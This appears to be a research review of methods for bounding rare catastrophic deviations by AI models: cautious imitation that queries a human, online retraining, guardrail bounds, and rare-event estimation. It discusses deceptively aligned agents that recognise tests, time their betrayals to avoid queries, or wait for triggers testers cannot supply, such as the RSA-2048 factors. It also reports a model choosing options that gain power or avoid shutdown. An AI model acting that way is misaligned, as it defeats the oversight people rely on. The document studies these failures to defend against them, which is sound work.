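Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that imitates a human demonstrator in surroundings that never reset, so that a mistake can have lasting effects. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each candidate gives a probability to every action in every possible situation, and each has a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

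1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the choices the demonstrator has made.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer sets α, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

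In the agent log where the next command could switch off the monitoring software, the imitator might have kept two candidates. The honest one gives a 99.9% chance that the demonstrator leaves the software on and 0.1% that she switches it off. The other has predicted her perfectly so far, but here it gives 99% to switching it off and 1% to leaving it on. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either candidate gives it, which is 1% for leaving the software on and 0.1% for switching it off, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 98.9%. If the demonstrator then leaves the software on, the odds in favour of the honest candidate rise about a hundredfold.

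In any format, as long as the honest candidate stays on the shortlist, the probability that the imitator chooses an action on its own is never higher than the probability that candidate gives it. Cohen and colleagues don't assume that new situations resemble earlier ones, and the density ratio doesn't appear in their theorems. If candidates that agreed on web text disagree about a log, the imitator makes a query, so a change of format leads to more queries without making the imitator less safe.

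They prove that the true model of the demonstrator always stays on the shortlist with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is finite, so the imitator may never stop asking, but it has to ask less and less often. Their final theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been very unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout.

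In a toy test, the demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

The proven limits are much looser than this. The test used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the candidates started with equal weight, the true one would leave the shortlist with a probability of at most about five in a billion. But the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. With the same settings, the theorem about unlikely events gives no meaningful limit unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about e to the power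 of −6 × 10¹⁹. The theorems therefore prove that finite limits exist, but they don't give a useful estimate of how much querying safety requires. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the work, Cohen put 75% on the looseness being a weakness of the proof rather than of the algorithm.

### How many queries?

Christiano replied with an example in which any cautious imitator would need very many queries. There are N candidates, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all N − 1 bad candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad candidate objects to the right action while the rest endorse it.

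With ten candidates, every decision initially splits them nine to one. The lone dissenter is usually wrong, but on the fatal decision it is the only one that is right, so the imitator can't safely follow the majority. Christiano concluded that the imitator would have to ask every time, but each answer rules out some candidates, so ten decisions would take five or six queries on average and nine at most. Cohen agreed that this doesn't solve the problem, because the number of queries still grows in proportion to N.

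If the candidates start with equal weight, N is 1 divided by the prior weight of the true candidate. Christiano thought that a realistic prior would give the correct model of a person a weight below 1 in 2^(10¹⁴), which would make the number of queries absurdly large. Cohen answered that most wrong candidates are unlike those in the example. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the candidates that outweighed the true one would probably have predicted something else, and that single observation would eliminate them. The difficulty begins only when the remaining wrong candidates can all predict well and err on purpose. The relevant quantity is then the weight of these treacherous candidates relative to the true one.

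The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a query count for a simplified case with two possible actions, 0 and 1, and candidates that make definite predictions. The true candidate has a prior weight of at least δ, and the malign candidates have a total weight of at most ε. The program discards every candidate with a weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the weight of the candidates predicting each action, counting only those that haven't yet made a mistake. It acts if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if all the remaining candidates agree, and otherwise it asks.

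A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign candidates have a total weight of at most ε, so the other candidates would have chosen the same action without them. When neither action has such a lead, the two actions have nearly equal weight, and the answer to a query eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is about ε. Each surviving candidate has a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ of them are left, and every further query eliminates at least one. The total is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries.

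If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, there are about 10 queries in the halving phase and up to 1,000 afterwards. This limit doesn't depend on how many requests the program handles or what format they come in. A new format can make the queries happen sooner, because candidates that had always agreed may disagree on it, but it can't raise the limit.

Christiano accepted the calculation but doubted that ε/δ was small. A model might take a trillion bits to describe, and he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At a billion queries a day, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take over three billion billion years. If the treacherous model acted through small shifts in probability, he expected the number of queries to grow with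 the square of ε/δ.

Cohen's best guess remained that the intended model is the simpler one. He added that a single treacherous candidate isn't the problem, even if it has n times the weight of the truth, because one query interrupts its betrayal. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, because anyone could pad the short one with meaningless bits.

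Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous candidates would spread out their betrayals. Cohen saw no reason they would, since using up the supply of queries would help the other treacherous candidates but not the one that gave itself away. Christiano argued that a candidate should avoid moments when many others would also betray, because the program is likely to query then. He thought that developers who can make a billion queries, and who face at least a billion competent treacherous models, should expect to lose roughly what the billionth-best opportunity for betrayal is worth. That loss may be very small for a model that answers cookery questions but could be large for one that runs commands on company servers all day, so a move to agent logs could increase it even with the same number of queries.

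### When no candidate is right

All of this assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates and has positive weight, an assumption known as realizability. Cohen and colleagues say that this strong assumption can't hold in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person, and they hope that approximate versions of the theorems are possible. The assumption covers formats too. A candidate that matches the demonstrator on web pages and emails but misrepresents how she handles logs isn't the true one, and if every candidate misrepresents her in the same way, their predictions will agree and the imitator won't ask.

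This could easily happen with neural networks. Researchers can't list every possible program, so they would probably train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a reason to ask. One participant in the forum discussion worried that the networks would share quirks, and Hubinger cited evidence that models trained by the same basic process behave in highly correlated ways. Cohen agreed that their errors might coincide and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Networks trained on the same web text, with no agent logs, might well generalise to those logs in the same wrong way.

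The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the person or the imitator chooses it. This assumption could fail for agent logs if, for example, a server checked a program's commands less carefully than a person's.

Without a list of candidates, an imitator needs another basis for applying what it learned in one situation to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that there is some measure of distance between inputs, and that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for any input close to it. The paper aims to limit the total chance of catastrophe over a lifetime, which is much harder than keeping the average error low. A system that has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each of 10,000 independent decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding it on all of them.

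Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case a learner either keeps asking its mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that a learner could master in a setting without catastrophes, then the share of decisions on which the learner asks and its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall to zero over time.

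The distance assumption is close to the premise of broad generalisation, but is precise enough to use in a proof. If a question about eggs in a chat template is close to the same question on a forum, the learner can reuse the answer. Plaut and colleagues only require that some suitable measure of distance exists, and the learner doesn't have to know all its details. But the assumption concerns which actions are good, so it would hold for the egg questions however a trained network behaved. It helps a learner controlled by their algorithm, but gives no reason to think that an existing language model would treat the two questions alike.

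Developers may also want a system that works without a person on call. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes an imitator that can halt partway through a task instead of asking for help. It receives an expert's recorded actions in the training environment, and recordings of the situations the same expert passed through in the new environment, without the actions. The imitator keeps all the policies that agree with the recorded actions, picks one to follow, and chooses a small set of others as validators. It stops the first time any validator disagrees with the policy it is following.

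With enough recordings, this imitator provably does almost as well as the expert up to the point where it stops, however much the environment has changed. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible policies and doesn't depend on the length of the task. If a policy took a trillion bits to describe, an error of 1% would require roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ recordings, ignoring constant factors. That is impractical, but far fewer than the 2 to the power of a trillion needed if the requirement grew in proportion to the number of policies.

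The guarantee that the program rarely halts holds only in the training environment. In a new format, it could satisfy the theorem by halting at the first line of every agent log, and it may have to if the logs have nothing in common with its training data. Goel and colleagues point out that in such a case even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment can't determine what the expert would do in the new one. Their method also needs recordings of an expert working in the new format, which may not exist for a newly released tool.

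### Correcting mistakes after they happen

Asking first is expensive, and for most requests it is also unnecessary. If a model gives a bad answer about eggs, its developer can train it on a better one the next day. Christiano built a general argument on this by considering what he called low-stakes situations, in which no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, in decisions, before the model learns from what it has just done. His aim is for the model's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned model, to be at most of the order of

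ρ × k × √T

Since the shortfall grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. If we treat a whole day's requests as one decision, retrain the model every night, and ignore the constant factor, then k is 1 and ρ is the most damage the model can do in a day. After 100 days, the total shortfall is at most 10 days of worst-case damage. After 10,000 days, it is at most 100 days of worst-case damage, or 1% of the maximum.

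The limit comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner makes a prediction, finds out how well it did and adjusts. The inputs can follow any sequence, so tomorrow's requests need not resemble today's. If a company launches a new agent tool, the model may handle the tool's logs badly until retraining corrects this, but the total harm is small if each mistake is small.

The argument has gaps even for low stakes. The proof in online learning theory works for bowl-shaped loss functions, which neural networks don't have. Christiano thinks something similar probably holds for networks, as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. He also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly, which fails when a command passes its tests but opens a security hole. He adds that low-stakes decisions can still be unsafe, because thousands of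 small changes that people don't understand could make a situation worse.

Hubinger objects to relying on continued training because learning online for t steps amounts to training on the earlier steps and then deploying on step t. If the decision at step t is catastrophic, the update that follows comes too late. Christiano doesn't really disagree on this point, because his limit is useful only when ρ × k is small compared with what is at stake.

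An inner agent that understood this arrangement would deviate where ρ is large. So the important feature of agent logs for this argument is that the model's output becomes an action. A chat answer usually passes through a person who can ignore it, while a command can delete a company's backups in a second. Retraining can cope with the unfamiliar layout in either case, but if the command is ruinous, even a billion similar logs in pretraining would not help.

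### Counting dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues limit the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, without relying on asking or retraining. Their system estimates whether statements are true, and a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor rates as too likely to contribute to a specified harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it doesn't.

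They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss and prove that, at any point in training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training can make dangerous ones a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be one, which rules nothing out. The proof only averages over the bands and takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

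They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. To allow this harm, the predictor might have to pass dangerous replies as safe at 100 critical moments for each user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

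The chatbot example treats the 10,000 errors as independent only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But an inner agent would make the errors dependent. If a predictor contains a process that wants the users harmed, the errors have one cause, and the relevant share is that of predictors containing such a process. The bound still holds, because R_shell is by definition the true share of predictors that show the pattern, whatever produces it. But the tiny figure from the chatbot example can't be used to estimate R_shell when an inner agent causes the errors, which is the case that matters most here.

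In the bands with very low loss, R_shell resembles the ratio that Christiano and Cohen disputed. Both compare the prior weight on malign models that predict well with the prior weight on honest ones. If Christiano's 100 bits were right for this design, dangerous predictors could make up most of a low-loss band. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training data separates claims from the people who make them, so there is less reason for the predictor to take on human goals. Christiano's worry doesn't address this argument, but neither side has measured the ratio.

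They argue that C_bad should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Training could therefore favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does respond to. They suggest checking whether quantities such as gradient size can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. They also suggest training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. They acknowledge that nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly.

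LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor as outside the safety case. The paper also excludes attacks through malicious queries and cases in which several predictors interact. Its guarantee is relative to the best conclusions available from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. No such system exists yet, since the paper states requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but doesn't give a finished method.

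### The format question inside the design

The theorem does not compare how often an input appears in training with how often it appears in use. It classes a predictor as dangerous by the effect of its answers once released, so a predictor that misbehaves only on an unfamiliar kind of query is already counted. The difficulty appears instead in R_shell. If some kind of query is rare in training, a predictor can be wrong about it with almost no increase in loss, and more dangerous predictors fit into the low-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give real weight to the questions about harm that the guardrail will use. This makes the important format familiar, much as a developer might by adding agent logs to the training data.

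A related problem affects the predictor's accuracy. In this design, most text goes into the data as a report that somebody made a claim, for example "A cookery site stated in 2019 that a hard yolk takes ten minutes." The plain form, "A hard yolk takes ten minutes," is for measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. People who want an honest answer ask in the plain form. But outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data consists of reports, and Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the plain form may not generalise to fields where training rarely used it. In such a field, a question in the plain form is an unfamiliar format.

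They reply that training will use the plain form everywhere, even where no observed data does. When a report makes a claim, the plain version of that claim is one possible explanation for why somebody made it, so the predictor must give it a probability. That probability affects how well the predictor accounts for the report. One fact about eggs can explain hundreds of recipes in several languages, so they expect plain facts to become the simplest explanations and their meaning to carry over to new subjects.

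This is a sensible reply to the worry about honest errors, but it isn't a proof. They describe these expectations as premises that must be tested in a working system. The claim that the predictor becomes accurate also assumes outright that, with enough training, its answers approach the ideal ones on the queries it will receive in use. A guarantee of accuracy for any format would have to prove that assumption.

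The proposed tests compare a plainly stated claim with the same claim presented as a report, including in fields where the training data contained it mostly as a report. A modest number of comparisons would probably detect a predictor that had failed to learn what the plain form means. But an inner agent that answered both forms correctly except on a few questions about harm would pass almost all of them.

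## Can rare deviations be measured before deployment?

Testing a model on the kind of input it will meet in use avoids the two unknowns that make the rare-input bound unverifiable for deployment. But a test of any practical size will probably find no deviations, whether the model is safe or would deviate later.

### What clean tests allow

Suppose the model deviates on a share p of its uses, and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no deviations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. At any higher rate, the developer would see at least one deviation more than 95% of the time, so n tests without a deviation give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

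If a million tests show no deviations, the upper limit on the deviation rate is about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 deviations in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a deviation. To exclude an agent that deviates once per 10 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 30 trillion tokens of output without a deviation and a reliable way to check all of it.

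*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals, the standard exact confidence intervals for a proportion, to the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. A second method searches the tree of possible continuations for branches that are likely to end in harm, which gives a proven lower limit even when harm is extremely rare. A lower limit can show that a model is dangerous, but a developer needs an upper limit to show that harm is rare.

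The 3/n limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use to the model as well as to the developer. Models can often tell tests from real use. If an agent recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well in those, a million clean tests provide only as much evidence as 10,000 unrecognised ones, and the limit rises to 300,000 deviations in a billion uses.

### Rare answers to a known request

A deviation can be rare because the request is rare, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to an ordinary request. An agent that deviates at random produces the second kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured something similar in five small post-trained models, using 313 harmful requests with no attempt to trick the model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully.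 When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that pushes it towards complying. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If those probabilities are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, each appearance of the answer counts as a hundred-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

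The method works on one request at a time, so the developer has to know the request, including its format. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was 5 in a trillion as first written and 0.15% in the worst rewording, 300 million times higher. The smaller figure is too low to check by brute force, and picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical change. But if rewording a request within one layout can change the estimate this much, an estimate made in a chat template is weak evidence about the same request in an agent log.

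These models failed to refuse, which doesn't require an inner agent. An agent's deviations would probably be harder to catch this way. Steering a model towards compliance makes it more likely to explain how to write a fraudulent email, but it might not reveal a security hole that an agent was saving for later. Angell and colleagues also warn that their judge model can be wrong, and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm the judge doesn't notice.

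### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst request in a much larger deployment would be. They gave every request an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request can have a measurable elicitation probability even if it has never produced a bad answer.

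"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the largest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast shrinks it by another third for each further tenfold increase in requests. That gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the paper fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set and extended it.

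The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. It used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the requests.

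An experiment by Jones and colleagues on misaligned actions is closer to the behaviour at issue here. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, under each prompt, to choose an option that gained it power, avoided a shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions a developer would need to forecast, where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option the more likely choice.

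These forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues write that they didn't study shifts between the two, and that users may use models in new settings as capabilities grow. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen requests, but they made their test and deployment sets by randomly splitting one collection. To use either method, developers therefore need to know the deployment format and its mix of requests in advance.

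A deceptively aligned agent could also defeat the forecast, even if the format were known. The forecast works because requests slightly less effective than the worst one already have raised probabilities. An agent that does nothing until it is confident that deviating is safe might have an elicitation probability near zero on 999,999 requests and near one on the next. The ten highest values in a test of 1,000 would then reflect only ordinary errors. If the agent's willingness to deviate rose gradually with the evidence that it was safe, the trend might reveal it. Nobody has tested forecasts on a model of either kind.

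### Estimating without an example

In its 2024 proposal on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center set out to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one. The proposal assumes a catastrophe detector, a second network that outputs 1 if the model's action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Joining the model to the detector gives one network that maps each input to 0 or 1, and the goal is to estimate how likely it is to output 1 on an input drawn from some distribution.

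A developer could estimate that probability by analyzing how the network computes its output. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when 20 features of an action are all extreme, and each is extreme 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate to expose a deceptively aligned model. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising training would have a small chance of mistaking a test for deployment and taking a catastrophic action. A benign model would almost never take one, since such actions are too complicated to perform by accident. The center hopes the two probabilities would be far enough apart for a rough estimate to distinguish them, even though both would be too small to see in tests.

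The simplest version models the activations layer by layer. It starts with a description of the input distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with a given mean and covariance. It then finds the Gaussian that best fits the activations after the first layer, uses that to find the one for the second, and so on until the last one gives a probability that the output is 1.

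The center considers this framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. One is that it discards information about how the network computed each quantity. Suppose the first layer passes on its input x along with h(x), a random-looking yes-or-no function that returns "yes" for half of all inputs. The second layer recomputes h(x) and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But a simple description of the first layer's output can't capture how h(x) depends on x, so the framework treats the two values as independent and estimates the probability as 0.5.

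The other reason is that a probability distribution over activations is the wrong kind of description. If it includes only activations that real inputs could produce, the estimate can be above zero only if the distribution already covers a catastrophic input. Suppose a function is equally likely to have no catastrophic input or exactly one among N, and finding out which is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate is 1/(2N), but this method would generally give zero. Including impossible activations doesn't help, because a network can check its own activations for consistency. These checks would always pass on real inputs, but some would fail in the estimate, and the result could have little to do with the real network.

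### Experiments on small networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first tests of such methods on language models. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and the rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, measured the true rates on 4.3 billion random inputs, and limited each method to 65,536 runs.

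Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unusual they were. The best method that didn't search for inputs split each recorded activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both beat random sampling, but importance sampling did better.

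That result disappointed the center because a method that has to find a bad input fails where the proposal was meant to help. Wu and Hilton gave a theoretical example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the hash behaves like a random number.

In 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* re-examined the same three models and eight kinds of input. The 2024 comparison had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, the searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, the worst possible error for someone trying to rule out a catastrophe. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially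 for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. On average, its estimates were closer to the truth than those of the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

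The Alignment Research Center now aims to beat random sampling by understanding a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

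In 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported a first success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For simple networks with random weights, its algorithm estimated the average output without running the network. With as much computation as N random samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But the inputs were also random numbers, and extending the method to trained networks, the only kind that could contain an inner agent, is still an open problem.

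### Inputs the testers cannot write

Each of these estimates is a probability over a chosen distribution of inputs. The center concedes in an appendix on distribution shift in its 2024 proposal that the estimates could be very uninformative about what happens in practice, and it suggests two ways to widen the distribution.

One way to look for rare deviations before deployment is to add noise to the training data. In the limit, this gives a uniform distribution over all possible inputs, which includes any catastrophic input that exists. But realistic inputs make up only a tiny fraction of that distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular 1,000-token agent log has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰.

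The other option is to use a red team, people or AI systems that try to provoke failures. Their procedure defines a distribution over inputs, so a developer could estimate the probability that an input from it would be catastrophic instead of waiting for the team to find one. This estimate could account for formats that the team could invent but did not try.

Wu and Hilton proposed testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. This removes the need to know the format in advance, but the bound still depends on the density ratio. If some inputs are a trillion times as common in deployment as in the wide distribution, the upper bound on the deviation rate in deployment is a trillion times the estimate. Guaranteeing fewer than one deviation in a billion uses would then require a reliable estimate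 below 10⁻²¹. The experiments on trained networks went no lower than 10⁻⁹.

Neither way of widening works if a deceptively aligned model expects to meet a particular input that its testers don't know about or can't construct. The center's examples are the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that the model thinks somebody will eventually solve, and a prediction about the future that the model reached by obscure reasoning. The prime factors of RSA-2048 are an input of this kind. If each is 1,024 bits long, a random string of that length matches one of them with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. A developer would dismiss even a perfect estimate this small as noise, yet the agent could be almost certain that the input would eventually appear.

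The center answers that the developer should understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model has information that its input will eventually include the correct factors, that information is somewhere in the model, and the estimate should include it. The developer then wouldn't need to know the factors, only that the model would deviate when they appeared.

A former researcher at the center doubts this in the forum post *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would appear together in 8 of every trillion prompts, but people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. That correlation is a fact about users, and studying the model won't reveal it unless the model has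 learned it. The center accepts this limit because a model can't plan around what it doesn't know. The former researcher replies that after a year there he still couldn't explain what it meant to know as much as the model. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own signal, this is the old problem of extracting what a model knows, and modelling distributions of inputs doesn't obviously help.

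In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The center now wants to explain why a model does well on its training data and use that explanation to predict where the model will do badly. If the explanation were that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, a developer could expect trouble in deployment without having seen any deployment inputs or their format.

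### A known format with unknown triggers

The methods differ in how much they require a developer to know about future inputs.

| Method | Must the developer know the deployment format in advance? |
|---|---|
| Random tests | Yes, and the mix of requests |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Yes, down to the wording of each request |
| Forecasting from the worst test requests (Jones and colleagues) | Yes, and the mix of requests |
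| Estimates over a chosen input distribution (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Not exactly, but the distribution must give the format some probability, and the limit loosens as that probability falls |
| Explaining the model's training behaviour (Alignment Research Center) | In principle no, but nobody has yet done this for a trained language model |

For the first three, unknown triggers in a known format are much easier to handle than an unknown format. Suppose a developer has run a million tests on current requests without finding a deviation, and next month a new tool will supply 1% of all requests in a format the model has never seen. The upper limit on next month's deviation rate is then about 1%, or 10 million deviations in a billion uses, and more tests in the old formats won't lower it. Once the developer has the tool's logs, 30,000 tests on them with no deviations would reduce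 the tool's part of the limit to about 1,000 deviations.

The developer can often get such logs before release, because programmers choose the layout. A company that writes its own chat template knows it exactly, and can run a small trial to collect realistic requests to put in it. Tools written by customers or other companies are harder to anticipate. For those, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use and forecasting how long the deployment can safely continue. This works for formats nobody foresaw, but only if the probability rises before the first serious failure.

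Knowing the deployment format doesn't help testers much in detecting the rarest triggers. An agent waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 would pass every test in both familiar and new chat templates, because testers can't supply the factors.
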